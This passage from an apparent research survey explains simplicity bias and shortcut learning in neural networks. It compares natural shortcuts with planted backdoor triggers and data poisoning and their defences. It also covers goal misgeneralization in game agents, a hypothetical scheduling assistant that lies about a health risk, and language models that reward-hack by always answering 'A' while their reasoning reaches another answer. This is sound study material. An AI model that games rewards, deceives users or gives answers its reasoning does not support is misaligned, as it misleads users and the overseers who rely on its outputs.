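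The team built artificial datasets with 50 features, each of which was enough to predict every label. One feature needed a single cut-off to do this, and the other 49 needed four. To test which features a trained network used, the team shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect on its answers. The result was the same with 249 complex features. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy once the team removed the simple one.

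Another test used collages of a handwritten digit from MNIST above a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class always paired the digit 0 with a car, and the other always paired the digit 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by relying entirely on the digits, and randomly swapping the photographs didn't change their outputs. Yet a network trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly. Shah and colleagues did not count boundary pieces for either half, so calling the digit the simpler cue depends on an analogy with the artificial data, which seems reasonable.

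Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex ones are more accurate. In one dataset, a feature with a single cut-off could predict 95% of the labels, while any one of several features with seven bands could predict all of them. The networks relied only on the single-cut-off feature and got about 95% of the test examples right. They got more than 98% of the training examples right, so they must have fitted some exceptions another way, probably by memorizing them.

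The collages are also relevant to the objection that natural triggers are just universal perturbations. When the team computed a universal perturbation for one of these networks, 99.3% of it fell on the digit half. In this case at least, the perturbation exploited a cue the network had learned from its data.

### Short descriptions

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared several cues at once. They trained networks on pictures of plain shapes whose colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label perfectly. The test pictures were distinguishing examples, in which these properties matched different labels. If a picture has the size typical of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, the network's answer shows which cue it uses.

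Colour determined almost every answer of a simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer. A ResNet-20, a small image network, also relied mainly on colour but responded somewhat to scale, shape and orientation, in that order. Results were similar across ten random starting points. When the team made colour uninformative, the networks relied on scale instead.

The team made ethnicity, gender and age all match the label in photographs of faces. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as colour had. The three cues together did not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on matching pictures, which suggests the networks had also found a cue nobody had labelled.

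Scimeca and colleagues explain the order of preference by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This can't be computed in general, so they estimated it by the size of the smallest ResNet-20 that could memorize the labels for a single cue with less than 1% error. This took about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference.

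An earlier theoretical result suggests why a short description might matter. It bounds the probability that a network with random parameters computes a particular function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a > 0 and b are constants. Complex functions can therefore occupy only a tiny share of the parameter space. If simple functions fill most of the rest, training is more likely to end at one of them.

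To test this, the team took networks that used a given cue, disturbed their parameters and retrained them. Networks that used colour returned to it even after a large disturbance, whereas networks that used orientation gradually switched to colour. However, shape ranked above scale by this measure, so the size of the regions only roughly matches the preferences.

The complexity estimate is also somewhat circular, because it uses how easily a ResNet fits a cue to explain which cue a ResNet learns. Two very different kinds of network also relied on colour, which makes this less of a concern.

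### Availability and predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how often a cue indicates the right label (its *predictivity*) from how easily a network can extract it from the input (its *availability*).

They generated data from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. To make the shortcut more available, they either multiplied it by a larger factor or passed the core feature through more layers of random nonlinear transformations. Two imperfect features can predict better together than either does alone, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. They therefore measured how much more the network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did.

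When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature, even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

Availability also affected which feature a model used in images. Each image contained a circle and a smaller square, and their colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle, even when its colour was less predictive. This could be why backgrounds so often become shortcuts, since they fill most of a photograph. In Waterbirds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds shown against mismatched backgrounds.

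Hermann and colleagues derived how a feature's scale and predictivity trade off in an idealized two-layer network. If a is a feature's scale and μ is a number that increases with its predictivity, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ ≈ 1.04. In this theory, the network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature if its scale is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

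*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses a related definition, measuring the simplicity of a spurious feature by the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix. This is the feature's variance in the direction where it varies most, so doubling the feature's scale quadruples it.

None of these definitions depends on who put the cue there, so in principle they also apply to planted triggers. But the bright pixel that Gu and colleagues planted in MNIST worked despite having the smallest possible footprint. It was easy to extract in other ways, because it was always in the same place in an otherwise dark corner. More importantly, its relation to the labels differed from that of every cue in these experiments.

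### Gradient starvation

Learning one cue can keep a network from learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one, and called this effect *gradient starvation*. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed it for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and the margin is m = y·f(x), where f(x) is the network's output. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)). In each training step, the example changes the weights in proportion to

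1 / (1 + e^m).

This factor is close to 1 when the network is confidently wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. In the packing shed, starvation would go as follows:

1. At the start, m is about 0 and the factor is 0.5 for every photograph. The network gets strong updates towards using both the blue strip and the yellow skin.
2. The network learns the strip faster, perhaps because it always has the same colour and position. The strip predicts every label, so the margin rises on every photograph.
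3. When the margin reaches 5, the factor is below 0.007, about 75 times smaller than at the start.
4. Any further update towards skin colour has to come from these same photographs, so it is now tiny as well. The network may never learn to judge the skin properly.

Pezeshki and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

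dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0,

meaning that the network responds less to feature j if feature i is made stronger. They proved that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, in an approximation for very wide networks that makes the output linear in the parameters.

They also showed the effect in an ordinary small network. At first, no straight line could separate the two classes of training points, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularization and a different training algorithm did not restore the curved boundary.

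Their remedy, *spectral decoupling*, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights, which discourages high confidence based on a single feature. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The team had to tune four settings to achieve this.

Another experiment is a less clear test of the bias. The network was trained to distinguish low digits from high ones, and each digit's colour also predicted its label. The penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on test digits with the colours mostly reversed. But a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape could predict only 75% of them, while colour predicted 80% to 90%. Using colour therefore helped any model fit the training labels, whatever its bias. The network trained with the penalty still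 used colour, but with less confidence, so that shape could outweigh it.

Pezeshki and colleagues discuss an earlier thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. They argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because it leaves the network with no error to correct, so the network never learns chess.

The arrows always agree with good chess, just as the blue strip always agrees with ripe skin. But a star on a green peach labelled "ripe" contradicts the skin.

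### A calculation with two cues

A small example shows how much this difference matters. It is an illustration made up for the purpose, not an experiment. A linear classifier computes

f = w_core · x_core + w_cue · x_cue

and answers with the sign of f. In clean data, the core feature equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. Assume that training ends with the smallest weights (those with the smallest sum of squares) that give every training example a margin y·f of at least 1.

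If the cue is a redundant shortcut that equals 2y in every example, every margin is w_core + 2w_cue. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are w_core = 0.2 and w_cue = 0.4, so the core contributes 0.2 and the shortcut contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. If the shortcut is reversed at test time, the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the answer is wrong. A classifier with weight 1 on the core and 0 on the shortcut would fit the labels just as well, but its weights are larger. If the shortcut were 3y instead of 2y, the core's contribution would fall to 0.1, a small example of gradient starvation.

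Now suppose the cue is a planted trigger. It has the value 2 in a few examples and 0 everywhere else, and the attacker labels the triggered examples +1 whatever the core feature is. The clean examples have no trigger, so they require

w_core ≥ 1.

A triggered example whose core feature is −1 requires

−w_core + 2w_cue ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are w_core = 1 and w_cue = 1. On a new example with the trigger and a core feature of −1, the trigger outweighs the core feature by 2 to 1. Neither condition depends on the number of poisoned examples, so the final weights are the same however few there are.

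Finally, suppose the attacker adds the trigger only to examples with a core feature of +1 and the label +1. These examples require w_core + 2w_cue ≥ 1. The clean examples already make w_core equal 1, which satisfies this constraint, so the trigger gets a weight of 0. This is an extreme version of what Turner and colleagues found when they added triggers to ordinary, correctly labelled images.

### Forced and chosen cues

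The model can fit the mislabelled examples only if the trigger has a weight of at least 1, so the trigger is a forced cue. The redundant shortcut is a chosen cue, because the model can fit the labels with any split of weight between the shortcut and the core, and only the preference for small weights determines the split. Dirty-label triggers are usually forced cues, and natural shortcuts are usually chosen ones.

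There are exceptions on both sides, because whether a cue is forced or redundant depends on the labels, not on anyone's intentions. The numbering cue in Tülu 3 was forced, although nobody planted it. A trigger planted on an image of an easily recognized bird is redundant if the image is labelled "bird".

The two kinds of cue also respond differently to a change in the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, tends in the linear case towards the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, rather than the one with the smallest sum of squares. For the redundant shortcut, both weights become 1/3. Reversing the shortcut still causes an error, but the margin changes from −0.6 to −1/3. For the mislabelled trigger, both weights remain 1.

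Changing the data also affects the shortcut and the trigger differently. A single example in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label would push its weight to 0, at least in this simple classifier. Adding clean examples would not affect the trigger, because the classifier would still have to fit the false labels.

### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The assumption about the smallest weights comes from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. They proved that if a linear classifier can fit all its labels, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually turns its weights towards the solution with the smallest weights, whose direction is called the *maximum-margin* direction.

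The process is extremely slow. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) gives the misalignment remaining after t steps as roughly 1/log² t. Ignoring constants, reducing the misalignment to 0.01 takes about 22,000 steps (e^10), and reducing it to 0.001 takes tens of trillions (about e^32). Bao also proved that the weights reach a rough alignment much sooner.

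The number of poisoned examples makes no difference to the classifier that training would eventually produce. But a handful of them contributes little to each early update, so in a real training run of limited length, the number can determine whether the classifier learns the trigger at all.

The classifier in the example also can't memorize individual examples, whereas a large network can. Suppose there are n poisoned examples, all with a core feature of −1, and each has a private mark of size 2 that occurs nowhere else. The classifier can now fit a false label by using the trigger, the private mark or both. If w_core stays at 1, the smallest weights put

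w_cue = n / (n + 1)

on the trigger. With one poisoned example, the trigger and the mark each get 0.5, and a new example with the trigger and a core feature of −1 ends in a tie. With nine, the trigger gets 0.9 and wins by 0.8. The trigger needs only one weight for all the poisoned examples, while memorization needs a separate weight for each. So even when the labels force a cue, a preference for small weights helps to explain why the model learns a general rule instead of memorizing the exceptions.

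A model can keep relying on a natural shortcut by memorizing the training examples that contradict it. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) generated data with a core feature that always equalled the label, a shortcut that was ten times as large but right only 90% of the time, and 298 features of pure noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but scored less than 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the noise to memorize the training examples where the shortcut was wrong. The team proved that the maximum-margin solution behaves this way when there are few enough such examples, a large enough shortcut and enough noise features. This resembles what happened with the 56 waterbirds on land.

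Puli and colleagues trace the problem to unequal margins, because cross-entropy allows a model to get larger margins on examples where the shortcut helps than on those where it fails, and the model does so. They designed losses that rise again once a margin passes a chosen level. In their linear setting, a model can have equal margins on all examples only if it puts all its weight on the core feature. The new losses also reduced shortcut learning in several image and text tasks.

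This remedy works only if the training data contains exceptions. For the fully redundant shortcut in the calculation, all the margins are already equal, so the remedy would not push the classifier towards the core. It also would not remove the trigger if all the poisoned examples were mislabelled, because the weights 1 and 1 give them the same margin as the clean examples.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little shortcut bias, and they proved that linear networks are unbiased towards more available features. These results may seem to conflict with the calculation, but both features in their experiments were imperfect, so the labels determined the best way to combine them in a linear model. A bias could therefore affect the result much less than it could with two redundant cues.

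The theorem defines "bias" more narrowly than the calculation does. It concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function, and in the linear case only one shape is possible. The derived function still gives more influence to larger features. For two equally predictive features with scales 1 and 2, it weights them in the ratio 1 to 4, or 0.2 to 0.8.

### How soon networks learn a trigger

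False labels require a network to learn the trigger eventually, but they don't determine when. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks in turn and recorded the loss during training. In every case, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. The network generally learned the more successful attacks faster.

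The slower attacks were a clean-label attack and two attacks that work on the network's internal features. But Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack was among the six fast ones, so a network can learn an attack quickly without false labels.

Li and colleagues built a defence on this difference. Early in training, whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the method pushes it back up. Poisoned images still tend to fall below this limit, so the 1% of images with the lowest loss are mostly poisoned. For the rest of training, the method increases the loss on this 1%, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target label. The trained networks were almost as accurate on clean images as networks trained without poison, and the attacks succeeded at close to the rate of random guessing.

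A simplicity bias would predict fast learning, but simplicity may not be the only cause. At a 10% poisoning rate, about 5,000 images share one target label and usually a very similar pattern, while the clean images of any class vary widely. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster when the team used more of them. Repetition therefore explains some of the speed, as it does in the original account of gradient starvation.

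Networks can also learn natural shortcuts early in training, as they did with the background in Waterbirds. This similarity is better evidence for a shared bias than the final behaviour of a backdoored network, because fitting the false labels would require that behaviour anyway. But the two experiments used different data and measures, and Li and colleagues did not include a natural shortcut in theirs.

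Simplicity can also be viewed in terms of network depth. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, a shallow side branch learned the trigger before the deeper network did. The proposed reason is that poisoned images share a pattern that a few neurons can link to the target label, while ordinary images need more processing. The defence lets the branch absorb the trigger and discards the branch after training.

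However, the deeper network can also learn the trigger, particularly when the pattern is too complex for the shallow branch to learn quickly. The defence therefore needs extra loss terms that push the branch and the deeper network apart. A preference for the simpler path affects where the network first learns the trigger, but it does not stop other parts from learning it later.

A single bias may well affect both kinds of cue, but it explains less about a forced cue than about a chosen one, where it can determine which rule the network ends up with. For a forced cue, the bias affects how quickly and where the network learns the rule, and whether the network memorizes the examples instead.

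### Changing the bias

If simplicity bias determines which of several redundant cues a model learns, changing the bias should change which cues it learns. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this by comparing Adam with ordinary gradient descent. In their artificial data, one class formed a single cluster and the other formed two, so the best boundary was bent. Networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one of the two informative features, while those trained with Adam learned a bent boundary that used both. The researchers proved this difference for a simplified version of Adam.

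The advantage carried over to more realistic data. On the datasets Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments), networks trained with Adam did better on the worst group than those trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method. But Adam does not always stop networks from relying on shortcuts. It did not restore the curved boundary in the experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, and Scimeca and colleagues used it to train two of the networks that relied on colour.

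Simplicity bias also depends on the length of training. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied small networks that start with tiny weights. They proved that early in training, the neurons that matter line up in a few directions, however many neurons the network has. Their analysis also shows the bias growing stronger late in training on data where the label depends on whether two features agree, so that neither feature is enough by itself. They suggest that features from the middle of training may be more useful for new tasks, and experiments with MNIST–CIFAR collages supported this.

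In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the network's *activation function*, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its combined input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The team represented the function by about 50 points joined by straight lines. In each round of training, an inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop then adjusted the points to improve that network's validation score.

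They tried this on collages with ten classes, in which the digit and the photograph both predicted the label. Networks with ReLU relied on the digits and did no better than the 10% expected from guessing on test collages where only the photograph was informative. One learned activation function shifted the networks towards the photographs and another led them to favour the digits, although the training collages were equally ambiguous.

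However, the outer loop used validation collages in which only one half predicted the label. These examples distinguish the two cues, so the method didn't rely on ambiguous data alone to select the cue the researchers wanted. The shift was also incomplete. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits.

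Even so, changing the activation function temporarily changed which cue the networks used. Teney and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias comes from the match between an architecture and its data, and is not inevitable with gradient descent. On ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU came to resemble other popular choices. This suggests that researchers arrived at today's bias largely by trial and error on tasks where it works well.

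## Agents that learned a correlated goal from a correct reward

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The layout changes from level to level, but the coin, the only source of reward, is always at the far right. Getting the coin and getting to the far right therefore earn the same reward in every level.

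Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels and then tested it with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Agents do pick up some coins this way, because many lie on the route. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. In a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner test by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had probably been hitting visible coins by accident too.

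A few training examples that distinguished the intended goal from the correlated one greatly reduced the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often, and raising that share reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level. The resulting agent also collected coins placed anywhere else in the level.

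Other proxies were harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze, to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. It later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. These agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

To find out what the CoinRun agent had learned, the team examined the two parts of its network. The *actor* chooses moves, and the *critic* estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The team then changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. The critic had apparently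 learned to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe a case that doesn't depend on a fixed position. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for going to the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

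The team then replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this partner too and received repeated penalties, doing much worse than an agent that moved at random. Its past rewards were part of its input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But its partners had always been right in training, so it had never needed to stop following one.

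This example arose in an agent built for other purposes, but the training method also rewarded accurate predictions of the partner's position. This may have made the partner an unusually easy cue to use, although it didn't reward following the partner.

### A goal or a misplaced detector?

One reason to call these proxies "goals" is that the agents reach them by new routes. The mouse got to the top right corner in mazes it had never seen, so it can't have been repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The CoinRun agent is a weaker example because moving right and jumping over hazards requires no destination, and the permeable wall suggests that it learned a direction instead.

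Langosco and colleagues checked their formal test on a small grid. The test compares how well an "agent" model and a "device" model explain a path. A path to the goal's former location had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the agent model and 30 under the device model. Lower values mean a better explanation, so the test classified the path as goal-directed. For a path that wandered when the starting point moved, the values were 72 and 69, which slightly favoured the device model.

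But the researchers had scripted these paths themselves, so the check provides little evidence about trained networks. The devices were also at a disadvantage because they could respond only to the type of square in front of them, whereas the agent model used the position on the grid. So the test ruled out a very simple reflex, but not a learned table that gives a direction for each position.

Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour be consistent with a goal, which lets them include systems that most people would not describe as having one. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". In every sample, the computer first asked for the values of two unknowns. When the researchers entered "6 + 2", Gopher asked, "What's 6?" They describe its unintended goal as asking the user at least one question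 before answering, but "Gopher copied the format of the examples" would be an equally accurate description.

A sceptic could argue that the maze agents learned the same kind of perceptual shortcut that image classifiers learn, rather than a wrong goal. Suppose an agent has a routine for navigating to a target and a detector that picks the target out of the image. If training ties the detector to the wrong property, the agent will navigate competently to the wrong thing.

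The best evidence for this reading comes from another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it seemed to have learned to pursue yellow things rather than lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the image for such agents had made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

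This happens because computers store images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. If it uses the green channel, a green line still looks like the target, but a red line may be hard to see. On a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines, and many had no strong preference.

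An agent's choice between red and green lines also predicted whether it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, explaining 56% of the variation between agents. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which a new random seed could change. The other 44% remains unexplained, and some agents may also have learned something about shape. One, for example, preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem.

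For these agents, I find the detector reading at least as plausible as a learned goal.

It also leaves much of the safety concern in place, since an agent with a misplaced detector still uses its full skill to reach the wrong object. The two readings lead to different predictions about more capable systems. A system that represents a goal could find new ways to achieve it. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant that lies about a health risk so that its user will keep meeting friends in restaurants. None of the experiments with game agents tested for this kind of behavior.

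### How rare can the distinguishing levels be?

Langosco and colleagues did not test any share of levels with randomly placed coins between 0% and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered this range in three small grid worlds by varying the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the correlated one. They tested shares from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Ordinary training, which samples levels at random and maximizes average reward, needed surprisingly many of these distinguishing levels to teach the intended goal.

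| Environment | True goal | Proxy goal | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did badly on distinguishing levels. To check whether they had become incompetent, the team also scored them on the proxy goal. The agents earned high reward on ordinary levels and high proxy scores on distinguishing ones, so they were still navigating well, but toward the proxy goal.

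Part of the reason is that failures on rare levels barely lower the average reward. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.9 points of reward in each of them, its average loss is only 0.009, so training puts little pressure on the behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall in average reward allowed in training, then some policy within that shortfall pursues the proxy on every level. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy, because that depends on the inductive bias.

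Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level and V is the expected reward under the true goal. In the example, the mouse's regret is 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 0.9 when it is elsewhere. An adversary that picks the levels with the most regret will therefore keep placing the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to look for it. The team proved that a policy that nearly minimizes worst-case regret also earns nearly the best possible true reward on any mixture of the available levels.

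This resembles the method Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, which trained on whichever group was doing worst, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy first. In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version also creates similar levels by making small random edits to the stored ones.

With the cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked with fewer. The version with edits worked in all three environments at any share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best reward for each level. That reward is usually unknown, so the adversary has to estimate it from the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In the keys and chests environment, an agent rarely did well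 by chance on levels with few chests. The adversary therefore underestimated the agent's regret on these levels, which were the ones that mattered, and the version with edits did worse than ordinary training.

The adversary also can't select levels that never occur. When the share was zero, the method could succeed only if the edits could create distinguishing levels. The method also needs a reward that is still correct in those rare situations, and a designer may well not have specified the reward correctly for a situation they never thought of.

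### What 108 maze agents preferred

When the training levels are consistent with more than one goal, it would be useful to predict which one an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using objects that each combined one of three colours (black, red or blue) with one of four shapes (cross, plus, diamond or ring). They trained 12 agents to reach one object each. They then trained eight copies of each agent further, one on each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents.

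None of these 108 agents saw two objects at once during training. For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They put each agent in 100 mazes for each pair and recorded which object it reached first.

Training gave the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent and predicted the chance of choosing A over B with the formula used for chess ratings:

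P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 100 points, for example, means a 64% chance. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for an average of 89.73% of these held-out pairs. This average excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with a second, irrelevant object in the maze.

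This kind of consistency fits the claim that the agent has goals, but a detector that responds strongly to crosses and weakly to red would also rank objects consistently.

On average, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest. But which of the two mattered more depended on the particular shape and colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

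Early training also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, the first stage hindered new learning. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

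This blocking resembles gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned one cue has too little error left to learn another. An agent that already goes to red things will find the red cross without learning anything about crosses. The training curves support this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it didn't, because the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued.

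### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young call their small model of this process *latent policy gradients*. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten values, one for each colour and shape. An object's value is the sum of its features' values, and the agent is more likely to go to an object with a higher value. The model simulates each stage of training by raising the value of the current goal object until it reaches a fixed target. More noticeable features receive a larger share of the increase.

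A simplified example shows why this produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose the target value is 1, and all features are equally noticeable and start at 0.

| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

After the first stage in the middle row, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds only another 0.5, which red and cross share equally, so cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

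The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It has 57 adjustable settings, shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 79% to 88% of cases, depending on whether the measure included episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 72% to 77% of cases. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so an agent's training history mattered a lot, but the order of the stages had little effect overall.

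Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed can reverse an agent's preference, results for individual agents are less reliable than the averages.

### Does one ranking of simplicity fit both?

The image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues tested relied on colour first, then scale, then shape. Brown and Young found roughly the opposite, with shape ahead of colour, and cite earlier work in which image networks also favoured shape. Langosco and colleagues found a preference for colour, but the later experiments traced much of that result to colour channels. No fixed ranking of colour and shape fits all these results.

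The details of the images probably explain much of the disagreement. The walls in Brown and Young's mazes were black, so an agent looking for a black object needed its shape to tell it from a wall. A red object did not match the walls, and red was a fairly strong feature. In their fitted model, red and blue were both stronger than the diamond shape but weaker than the other three shapes used in training.

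Networks may still favour whatever is easiest to extract from the particular images they see, which is a looser claim. Brown and Young partly avoided a circular explanation by fitting their model to agents trained in one stage, then using it to predict the behaviour of agents trained in two. The model's error was about half the error from assigning equal chances to every outcome. Feature strengths measured in one set of agents can thus predict the behaviour of others in the same kind of maze, but nobody has shown that strengths measured in image classifiers can predict it too.

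### When the answer was always A

Language models can also learn a proxy from a correct reward. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options. They made two versions of the training set, one where the correct answer was always option A and one where its position varied. They trained ten small models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on each version with reinforcement learning, rewarding the correct letter and the required format. They tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions.

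Several models learned to choose A. Llama 3.1-8B chose it 94% of the time, and its accuracy was 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time after this training, compared with 33% after training with varied positions. But the larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mostly kept solving the problems. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is larger than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

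The order of training may have encouraged the shortcut. The models had to answer with a letter alone in the first stage, give the letter before their reasoning in the second, and reason before answering only in the last. A small model that can't solve a problem without writing out the steps had little chance of earning the early rewards reliably except by choosing A, so it was closer to being forced to rely on position than it might appear from the design.

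Some models could still do the mathematics. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, but answered A. Mishra and colleagues call this *reasoning-answer decoupling* and measured it in two ways. A program that compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer found it in 19% of this model's responses. Another language model, which judged whether the reasoning supported the right solution, found it in 66%. After training with varied positions, the figures were 0% and 6%. The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method, but both methods detected it.

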